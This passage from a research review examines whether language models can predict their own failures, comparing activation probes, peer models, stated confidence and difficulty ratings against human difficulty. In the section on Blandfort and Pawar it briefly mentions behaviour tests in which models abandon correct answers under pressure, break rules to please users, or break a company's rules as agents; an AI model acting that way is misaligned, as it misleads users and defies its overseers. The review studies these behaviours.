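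score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, with w = μ_right − μ_wrong,

where μ_right and μ_wrong are the two averages and μ is the point halfway between them. The method needs little data, and about 160 questions gave robust results.

On TriviaQA, this score predicted success with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. Without further fitting, the same direction reached 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city belongs to, 0.68 to 0.83 for the birth years of notable people, and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple sums. It was weaker for Olympic medal winners, at 0.59 to 0.77, and close to chance on GSM8K, at 0.50 to 0.60.

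Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained predictors that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA itself, the better of these text-based predictors beat the direction for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. On cities and birth years, the direction did better for every model. They conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text alone does not.

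These results could also be explained by a direction that represents only how well known something is. Among the birth years that one model answered correctly, those of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin had the highest scores, and that of David Keith, an American film-maker, had one of the lowest. Famous people appear often in training text, so their birth years are easier for nearly every model, and for people as well. A direction that represented only how well known something is would transfer from trivia to cities and birth years, as this one did. It would also predict the model's failures without representing anything specific to that model.

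Mathematical failures can be partly predicted in advance, despite the poor result on GSM8K. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to GSM8K itself, it classified 65% to 67% of outcomes correctly, compared with about 50% for the direction fitted to trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on MATH problems predicted success on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 in six of seven model settings. Mathematics seems to have its own signal, probably because a trivia question mostly tests whether the model has one fact, while a word problem can go wrong at any step of the working, after the probe has been applied. If the signal differs between subjects, it is more like a set of separate regularities than a general sense of one's own limits.

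One observation does connect the direction to what the models write. Some models answered "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to give an answer in a set format, and the questions they answered this way had the lowest scores, below those they attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction, so low scores were expected, but that does not explain why these questions scored lower than others the models got wrong.

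### Human difficulty and model success on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues provide the first comparison here of models' failures with people's failures on the same tasks, using the AMC contest problems. Each problem had a difficulty score from students' results and a success rate from each model's attempts. They used 800 problems to fit and select their probes and tested them on another 2,975. The table gives Spearman correlations on the test problems, first for linear probes and then for the predictors that use only a problem's words.

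| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own success predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, at all three reasoning settings. They counted a problem as a failure when the most common of the model's five answers was wrong. This is the best evidence that models register their own chances of failure, because it shows that the activations carry information about the model's failures that human difficulty lacks. Human difficulty is easier to recover from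 the activations than the model's own success in every column, but this does not settle whether models repeat human standards. A probe can recover human difficulty almost perfectly and still predict the model's failures badly if the model does not fail where people do.

A rough calculation with the partial correlation formula supports the view that the own-success probe tracks more than human difficulty. At the low reasoning setting, the probe's predictions correlate at about 0.65 with human difficulty and 0.58 with the model's measured success. For human difficulty to fully explain the correlation with success, it would have to correlate with the model's own difficulty at 0.89 (0.58 / 0.65). That is very unlikely, since Li and colleagues found no correlation above 0.39 between student and model difficulty on other exams. If the true figure here were 0.5, the probe's predictions would still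 correlate at 0.39 with the model's own difficulty after controlling for human difficulty.

The same numbers show that the probe's ranking of the problems is closer to the students' results than to the model's, although the probe was trained only on the model's results. Some of this gap is noise, because five attempts give only a coarse measure of GPT-OSS-20B's success rate, and no predictor can match the random part of it. Still, the probe's output agrees with the students' results at 0.65, so "the model's own view of difficulty" would be an incomplete description of it.

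The obvious objection here too is that word counts recover a large part of each signal without the model. But this applies at least as much to human difficulty. The activations improve on word counts by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success and by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty, although a higher starting point is harder to improve on.

The main problem is that word counts are a weak stand-in for an outside observer. In the trivia study, richer text summaries beat the models' own activations on the kind of question used for training. Even word counts did well on programming problems. Their AUROC was 0.83 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.81 for the probe, and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 0.91 for the probe. A language model that reads the same problem would be a much stronger baseline than text summaries or word counts.

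### Longer reasoning and the limits of measurement

GPT-OSS-20B solved 60.3% of the AMC problems at the low reasoning setting, 77.8% at medium and 83.7% at high. Across these settings, the correlation between the own-success probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that human difficulty and model difficulty diverge as the model learns to solve problems that people find hard.

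The probe's predictions may well have moved away from human difficulty and towards the model's own, but a probe that had merely become less accurate would produce the same pattern. Its correlation with the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40, a drop of about 31%, and its correlation with human difficulty fell by about the same proportion. If the predictions had shifted towards the model's own difficulty, the correlation with human difficulty should have fallen by more.

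There are good reasons to expect a less accurate probe at the high setting. One is the ceiling effect. Suppose that a model either always solves a problem or always fails it, and that f is the share it fails. Even a perfect predictor then cannot exceed a Spearman correlation of

√(3 × f × (1 − f)),

because all the solved problems tie with one another. This limit is 0.85 when the model fails 39.7% of the problems and 0.64 when it fails 16.3%. If the probe had stayed equally good relative to the limit, its correlation would have gone from 0.58 to 0.44, which is most of the way to the observed 0.40. Real success rates are not all-or-nothing, so this is only an approximation.

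AUROC has no such limit, and it also fell on the AMC problems, from 0.79 to 0.69. But the probe had fewer failures to learn from at the high setting, where GPT-OSS-20B would have failed roughly 100 of the 640 problems used to fit it, compared with roughly 250 at the low setting. The decline could therefore reflect a loss of information in the activations, too few failures to learn from, or both.

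Lugoloobi and colleagues report a similar decline for other mathematics problems, from an average AUROC of 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, but the evidence for it is weak. The average covers MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. About four fifths of the drop comes from the AIME, where the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.38, and GPT-OSS-20B failed only two of those problems at the high setting. On GSM8K, the AUROC fell moderately, from 0.767 to 0.680. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, it was 0.848 at the low setting and 0.855 at the high one, so reasoning does not always make a model's failures harder to predict from its activations.

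GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from only five attempts per problem, so its lower figure (0.58, against 0.64 for the Qwen models) is not good evidence that the larger model carries less information about its failures.

### Does the length of reasoning follow human difficulty?

The amount a model writes while reasoning is also a visible sign of its effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on AMC problems that students found harder, and that this link was stronger at higher reasoning settings. The model wrote at length even on hard contest problems that it reliably solved. They conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's uncertainty.

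Their plots complicate this conclusion, because output length also fell as the model's success rate rose, and this link too strengthened at higher settings. A model that wrote more whenever it was likely to fail would show both patterns, since problems that are hard for students tend to be hard for the model. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing outputs on problems that people find equally hard.

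The link with human effort also appears in other kinds of task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the length of models' reasoning correlates with people's response times at 0.34 to 0.89 across seven reasoning tasks. People are often slower on hard questions, but response time is not a measure of failure rate, and longer questions also take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone correlated with response times at 0.669, but the link between model and human effort remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B after correcting for question length.

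*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to making the comparison missing from the AMC study. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the length of models' reasoning correlated only weakly with people's response times across puzzles (0.16 to 0.30). Wang then compared attempts at the same puzzle, which holds human difficulty fixed. Models that failed a puzzle had written more than models that solved it. People, by contrast, spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, perhaps because some gave up early.

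The pattern was the same on intuitive reasoning questions, where models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than successful ones. A third task, on relations between things, gave the opposite result when Wang analysed the models alone, though each model had made only five to eight errors. Wang had only one attempt per model on each item, so these comparisons are between different models rather than between successful and failed attempts by the same model.

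Reasoning length thus seems to increase with both how hard humans find a task and how much trouble the model has with it. A model that rates a task after working on it could use the length of its reasoning as evidence of its own trouble, but it has no such evidence if it rates the task on sight.

### Why an internal signal need not reach the rating

A probe is trained on labels that record which questions the model got right, and the model does not have those labels. If a model often fails at geometry, its activations will encode that a question is about geometry, and the probe can learn to treat that as a sign of failure. The model itself need not connect geometry with failure. A successful probe may therefore show only that someone with the model's past results could predict its failures from its activations.

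A model's activations can predict whether it will answer correctly better than its stated confidence does. Such confidence is not a difficulty rating, but it is the closest thing to one whose internal workings researchers have traced. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 before they answered trivia questions. For two of the models, predictions from this number were no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, and for the other four they were two to seven percentage points better. Classifiers that used the activations at the first token of the answer beat the same guess by 5 to 22 points. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found also beat stated confidence for all six of their models on TriviaQA. On simple sums, though, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.913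 compared with 0.835 for the direction.

A model's internal signal of its accuracy can be almost unrelated to its signal for the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80, even when the model isn't asked about its confidence. The direction that tracks stated confidence is nearly at right angles to this one, so a question's position along one does little to predict its position along the other.

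*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence, and the two parts overlapped little. The paper also presents evidence that internal confidence affects whether the model declines to answer. A signal of likely failure can apparently influence a model's behavior without fully determining the confidence it states.

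*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces where that number comes from in the same model. The model first answered trivia questions, then was shown each question with its answer and asked for a confidence level. During this second step, the researchers shifted its activations at different points in the text. Shifts at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, while shifts at the last token before the answer had no effect. Copying the activations at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, stores the result at that line break, and retrieves it when asked for a confidence level.

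If difficulty ratings work in a similar way, the timing of the request matters a great deal. A model that has just answered could draw on this stored evaluation, but one that rates a question before trying it must rely on the question alone, and human difficulty is easier to recover from the question than the model's own difficulty is. However, Kumaran and colleagues did not study difficulty ratings, and they suppressed written reasoning in their main experiments.

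Some models state confidence that reflects their internal signals fairly well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of a model that forecasts events. Both separated right from wrong forecasts with an AUROC of about 0.76, although the stated probabilities were overconfident above 50%. In contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training can reduce such overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut the gap between Llama-3-8B's average confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to under 5.

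A request for a difficulty rating, such as "How hard is this problem, from 1 to 10?", leaves unspecified who would find the problem hard, while a request for stated confidence, such as "How likely are you to answer this correctly?", is about the model. A model could have a perfect internal signal that it will solve the AIME problem with the double-counting trap and still rate it 5, because most of the ratings in its training text describe what is hard for people.

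## The view that ratings describe what is hard for models in general

A model could predict its own failures well without knowing anything specific to itself. If language models tend to fail on the same tasks, a model that has learned which tasks these are will usually be right about its own failures too. Similarly, a new driver who has heard that new drivers struggle with parallel parking will usually be right to expect trouble with it. On this view, a rating of 8 out of 10 means roughly that language models get such tasks wrong, and it matches the model's own record only to the extent that the model is typical.

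Even an accurate difficulty rating may describe what is hard for models in general. According to *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model's correct report about itself might draw on access to its internal workings, on cues in the prompt, or on general knowledge of how language models behave. Probes for a model's own success don't settle the question either, because the information they find may not be specific to that model.

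### Why models fail on similar tasks

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text by similar methods, so they can pick up the same gaps and mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found that they often do, especially when both are accurate. The most extreme pair, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A match that close may mean the two have an undisclosed connection, so it isn't a guide to unrelated models. Giving the same wrong answer also differs slightly from failing the same questions, though a shared misconception will produce both.

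A model could learn what is hard for models from text about AI, such as articles on chatbots' mistakes. Or it could recognise features of a task that tend to make any model fail, such as a long chain of steps, without representing anything about AI. Many of these features also make tasks hard for people, so ratings based on them would partly match what people find hard.

There is some indirect evidence for and against this view. Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty ratings agree more with each other than with students' results, as one would expect if the ratings described a difficulty that models share. However, Lugoloobi and Russell recovered human difficulty from activations better than difficulty for models, although their labels measured difficulty for models poorly.

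### Testing for privileged access

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of the same task lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) credits the standard test for it to Binder and colleagues. The test trains one model to predict its own behavior and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information that the second lacks.

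Results are mixed for behavior other than whether a model answers correctly. *Would this change your answer?* trained two small models to judge claims about their own behavior and found that each predicted the other's behavior as accurately as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method and found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behavior more than explanations from other models did, even when those other models were stronger.

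Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did test correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 records of right and wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Each model learned to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a named model would get a question right, and its prediction was the probability it gave to "yes". The table gives the AUROC on about 3,500 other questions.

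| Whose success | What the predictor sees | Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen2.5-72B did better than Llama3-70B by 0.031 at predicting Qwen2.5-72B's success and by 0.006 at predicting Llama3-70B's. If Qwen2.5-72B is the better predictor overall and each model has the same fixed advantage in predicting itself, that advantage is half the difference between the two gaps, or about 0.0125. This is close to the 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' two models.

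An advantage this small could easily be noise. With 3,500 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, and Xiao and colleagues' two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own success from the question alone differ by 0.011. The calculation gives an advantage of 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 when it is paired with Qwen3-8B. All three estimates are positive, so a slight advantage may exist, but most of what a model can learn about its own success is clearly available to another model too.

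Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy more than AUROC, but their accuracy figures are less informative than they look because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that always predicted success would have done about as well as the two models did from the question alone. Llama3-70B was right about its own success 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B was right about Llama3-70B's success 78.2% of the time.

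When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger model, became much more accurate than Llama3-70B at judging Llama3-70B's answers, probably because it knew more of the correct ones. A model that has just made a mistake is also likely to miss it, because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to avoid it. Comparisons that show the answer therefore test general knowledge more than self-knowledge.

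Training might have hidden an advantage in self-prediction by teaching both models the same patterns, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's success, including its own. It predicted Mistral-7B's success with an AUROC of 0.844, whereas Mistral-7B predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.633. After adjusting for each predictor's skill and how predictable each target was, self-prediction was about 0.01 worse than prediction by another model.

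Xiao and colleagues' other experiments suggest more directly that much of what is hard for one model is hard for others. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted the success of Phi-3-mini, which was not among them, with an AUROC of 0.876. A predictor trained only on Phi-3-mini's record reached 0.853. The general predictor was trained on eight times as many records, and both predictors were given the answer, so part of the result may come from better checking of answers. But when given only the question, general predictors were still about two percentage points more accurate than those trained on the target's own record, so training on other models' failures apparently helped more.

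### Questions on which two models differ

A peer model can predict a target model's success as well as the target can, even if the target has privileged access to information about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. If a peer's activations contain information about the peer's own success, they will also predict the target's success on every question where the two have the same outcome.

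Accuracy averaged over all questions can hide a large difference between predictions from a model's own activations and predictions from a peer's. Suppose that each model's activations correctly predict its own outcome on 80% of questions, and that the two models have the same outcome on 80% of questions. The peer's activations then correctly predict the target's outcome on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, although they contain nothing specific to the target. Features of the question that both models represent could close much of the remaining 12-point gap. On questions where the outcomes differ, the target's activations are still right 80% of the time, but the peer's are right only 20% of the time, because they usually predict the peer's outcome, which is the opposite of the target's.

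Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and later added the larger Qwen3-32B. They used three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K, which resembles GSM8K). For each question, they recorded activations at the last token in every fifth layer, before the model wrote anything. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the target's own activations, and a peer probe uses another model's activations on the same question.

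On all the questions together, self-probes had no reliable advantage over peer probes. Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe by about 0.02 in AUROC on factual questions, while Llama's and Qwen2.5's roughly tied or did slightly worse. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so its advantage may only mean that Gemma represents questions more informatively. On mathematics, no model's self-probe had an advantage.

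Two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Part of this agreement would occur by chance, since two unrelated models that each solve 70% of the questions would agree on 58%. The agreement is still high enough that a peer's success is a good proxy for the target's.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the probes on only the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a peer probe could then learn to predict the peer's outcome and reverse it. The table gives the AUROC of the self-probe minus that of the best peer probe, averaged over layers.

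| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The self-probe did better in eleven of the twelve factual comparisons, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. The peer probes did slightly better on MATH. They also did better on GSM1K for the three smaller models, though any two of those models differed on only 142 to 216 of the problems.

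Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not five percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the distance between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1 that the self-probe makes up:

(self − peer) / (1 − peer).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score, so the peer probe's AUROC must have been about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. Across the factual comparisons, the same calculation gives self-probe AUROCs of roughly 0.49 to 0.57, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layer instead of an average, the advantage grew to as much as 0.081, but the self-probes' AUROCs were still only about 0.53 to 0.61. So the activations contain some information specific to the model, but they barely indicate which of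 two models will fail when only one does.

The test may overstate the advantage. In the invented example, the peer's activations do worse than guessing on these questions because they reflect the peer's own successes and failures, which are misleading there. An observer with no successes or failures of its own would not have this problem. Ashuach and colleagues tested one such observer, a model that only turns text into numerical summaries, but only on all the questions together. The self-probes had a small advantage over it on facts and none on mathematics.

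### Why facts and mathematics might differ

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from memory retrieval. Whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on chance details of its training that another model may not share. If retrieval has begun by the end of the question, the model's activations may reflect whether it is succeeding, while a peer's activations reflect the peer's own retrieval.

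The layers where the advantage appears fit this account. On facts, the self-probes had no advantage in the early layers, which mostly process wording. An advantage appeared around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew in later layers, where other research locates the recall of facts. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero in every layer.

By contrast, much of what makes a mathematics problem hard is visible in its text, where any model can identify the topic and the number of steps. Errors specific to one model often happen later, while it is solving the problem. The result for mathematics therefore applies only to predictions made before the model starts solving. It does not show that a model halfway through a solution lacks information about how the solution is going.

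Even on factual questions, the model-specific part of the signal is small compared with the part that comes from the names in the question. Ashuach and colleagues gave each model only a list of the names and nouns in a question and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. Since questions about well-known names are easier for nearly every model, a large part of this signal is probably shared across models. The probes also kept 76% of the advantage on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic, but they did no better than guessing on GSM1K.

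The memory account remains a hypothesis, because nobody has yet changed the activations along the direction that these probes find and checked whether the model then recalls facts better or worse. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states look the same whether it retrieves a right fact or a wrong one. If so, activations could reveal that a model has nothing to retrieve, but not that its memory is mistaken.

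### What models say about AI in general

Most of the tests so far trained predictors on records of right and wrong answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models directly. They compared 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, from six companies on nine tests of behavior. Most of these nine concern conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure or breaks a rule to please a user. One, called Capability, concerns accuracy on MMLU.

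Each test has several conditions. In Capability, a condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is the model's accuracy on 20 questions from it. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves, and those models' measured results, predicted each model's results. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the model's measured rates.

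| Source of the prediction | Accuracy by subject | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model on AI in general, from a description | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, shown the exact questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
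| Other models' measured results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Once a model could see the questions, asking it about itself instead of AI in general made almost no difference. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's accuracy better than its own answers did. This comparison slightly favours the other models, because averaging many predictions reduces random error. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers match its own accuracy and how well they match that of other models. In Capability, the correlations were 0.43 with the model's own accuracy and 0.40 with that of other models.

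Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself. They compared each model's measured rates with the average of the others and computed

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the two and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56, so other models' results leave just over half of the reliable variation unexplained. The estimated share was about 0.97 for one of the tests in which an AI agent can break a company's rules. For Capability it was only about 0.04, because the models largely found the same subjects hard.

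This low share makes the accuracy result strong evidence that models find the same subjects hard, but weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge. If nearly all models do worse in one subject than in another, a model that knows itself perfectly and one that knows only the general pattern will give nearly the same answer. Blandfort and Pawar add that accuracy is a special case, since a model has to predict both its answer and whether that answer is right.

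Models can have almost the same profile across subjects while differing on many individual questions, so the figure of 0.04 also does not mean that they share 96% of their failures on individual questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that models differ on a fifth to a quarter of individual questions. Averaging over 20 questions removes many of these differences, since two models can each score 15 out of 20 in the same subject and miss entirely different questions. The estimate of c also treats the answers within a subject as random draws, so it counts a model's lasting weakness on particular questions as noise.

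When a model gives the same answer about itself and about AI in general, both answers could come from its own attempt at the task. In a further experiment, run during development, Blandfort and Pawar had six smaller models predict one another's accuracy by name, with the exact questions in view. Predictions about another model correlated 0.21 with that model's accuracy and 0.28 with the predicting model's own. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that reading the questions starts the model's own processing of them, which affects its prediction whichever model it is asked about. The effect may be fragile, because the self-specific advantage they had seen on this set of subjects largely disappeared on new ones.

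### Text about what earlier AI systems could not do

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models' descriptions of themselves come from text about AI assistants. If difficulty ratings come from the same source, they may be out of date, because any account of language models' mistakes in a model's training data describes earlier models. For example, many people wrote about chatbots that miscounted letters or failed at long multiplication. A newer model that draws on these accounts might rate such tasks as hard even though it can do them.

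No published work seems to test this view directly, but one result fits it loosely. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models given only a description estimated the accuracy of capable AI agents at an average of 15 percentage points below the models' own measured accuracy, and estimated their own accuracy at 8 points below it. Old accounts of weaker systems would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary caution about giving very high numbers. When the models saw the exact questions, their estimates were too high, by 5 points for AI in general and 7 points for themselves.

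Other work finds overconfidence, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that all the models it tested remained overconfident even after repeated failures, although the Claude models became much less so. A model that judged itself by the failures of weaker systems should underestimate its chances of success. The hypothesis could still be true, because training text also contains exaggerated claims about AI, and a model could call a task hard for AI while still expecting to succeed.

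Similar doubts arise about what models say on other subjects. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI systems consistently estimate the risk at about 10%, although people disagree widely. The paper leaves open whether such estimates rest only on what people have written or partly on what the systems can do, and suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training.

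Difficulty ratings allow an easier test. Researchers could compare how often a model fails a set of tasks with how often models released before its training cutoff fail them. If the newer model's ratings followed the older models' failure rates even among tasks that it fails equally often and that people find equally hard, outdated text in its training data would be a likely explanation. The most useful tasks would be those that early models failed and newer ones reliably solve.

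### Why a tie with another model does not rule out self-knowledge

Knowing something about oneself does not require information that others lack. A tall person knows that they are tall, even though anyone can see it. Likewise, a model's rating could closely follow its own failures, with human difficulty held fixed, and still contain only information that another model could work out. Such a rating would be self-referential without privileged access. Xiao and colleagues' results are evidence against a large advantage from privileged access, but they do not rule out self-referential ratings of this kind.

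A tie between the target model and its peer can also conceal real privileged access. The peer may be a better predictor in general, so each model should predict both its own results and the other's. The peer may also share so many failures with the target that it can predict the target's failures from its own, as Ashuach and colleagues argue. Training on past results can interfere with the test too. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behavior, the training changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before training.

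Winning the comparison would not settle the question for ratings either, because a model's rating may not reflect the information in its activations. Testing this would require ratings from at least two models on questions that only one of them gets right. If each model rated the questions it missed as harder than the other model did, the ratings would reflect something beyond the difficulty that models share.

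## Whose errors stated difficulty ratings predict

To tell whether a model's difficulty ratings follow its own performance or people's, researchers need the model's ratings, its results, and people's results on the same tasks. Li and colleagues collected all three for 21 models, from Llama2-7B to GPT-5, on questions from four exams.

### Ratings and results on four exams

The 667 medical questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and more than 300 medical students answered each one. The 793 Cambridge questions test English reading and have difficulty values from item response theory. The 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions and the 1,385 SAT mathematics questions are labeled only easy, medium or hard.

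Each model estimated the difficulty of every question in the role of a teacher or test developer, with the correct answer shown, and tried to solve the question in the role of a test-taker, without the answer. Li and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare the estimates with the students' difficulty values, and AUROC to compare them with the same model's right and wrong answers. The table also includes the shared model difficulty that they estimated from all 21 models' answers.

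| | Medical licensing | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and student difficulty, average model | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Shared model difficulty and student difficulty | 0.134 | 0.309 | 0.304 | 0.386 |
| AUROC of ratings for the model's own errors, average model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Questions that over 90% of models solved | 75.6% | 35.6% | 45.5% | 54.6% |
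| The same, among the third hardest for students | 70.4% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 32.2% |

Across the four exams, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, and GPT-5 reached 0.34. The ratings predicted a model's own errors with an average AUROC of 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67.

A correlation and an AUROC are on different scales. The average model here failed about 18% of the questions. At that failure rate, an AUROC of 0.56 is equivalent to a Spearman correlation of about 0.08, and perfect prediction would give a correlation of only 0.67. So the ratings were weakly related to how hard the questions were for students, and hardly related at all to the model's own failures.

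Many questions were hard for students but easy for nearly all models, while the reverse almost never happened. On each exam, at most 1.3% of the third of questions that students found easiest were missed by more than half of the models.

The ratings also clustered towards the easy end, while the students' results were spread widely. By contrast, in *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum physics questions, GPT-5's chat version rated the questions as harder than human experts did. The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3 out of 5, while the model spread its ratings about evenly over levels 2 to 4. But the human ratings are expert judgements, and the experts may have underestimated how often people fail.

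### Size and agreement between models

In all five cases where Li and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, the larger one agreed better with the students about difficulty. The average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for Llama 2, from 0.24 to 0.35 for Qwen2.5, from 0.26 to 0.31 for Qwen3, from 0.31 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.44 for GPT-4.1. These results are more favourable to size than the paper's conclusion that making models larger does not reliably improve their estimates of student difficulty.

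OpenAI's reasoning models do not fit the trend. GPT-5 and o4-mini agreed with the students less than GPT-4.1 did, and at least half of the shortfall came from SAT mathematics, where their correlations were 0.25 and 0.29, against 0.48 for GPT-4.1. High ability alone does not explain these low correlations, though it may lead the models to rate nearly every question as easy. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, solved slightly more of the mathematics questions than GPT-5 did and still had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48.

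Li and colleagues found that the models agreed more with one another than with the students. They call this a "Machine Consensus" and describe it as a non-human perception of difficulty. However, models that had all learned the same human opinions about difficulty would also agree with one another, and they would disagree with the students wherever those opinions are wrong. The agreement shows that the models' ratings have a common source, but that source could be human opinion or shared failure.

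### Whether ratings match students better than model failures do

Li and colleagues also claim that the difficulty derived from models' failures matches student difficulty "even worse" than the ratings do. The first two rows of the table do not support this for the average model. Difficulty derived from failures matches student difficulty marginally better than the ratings do on three exams, and the ratings are the better match only on SAT mathematics, by 0.024.

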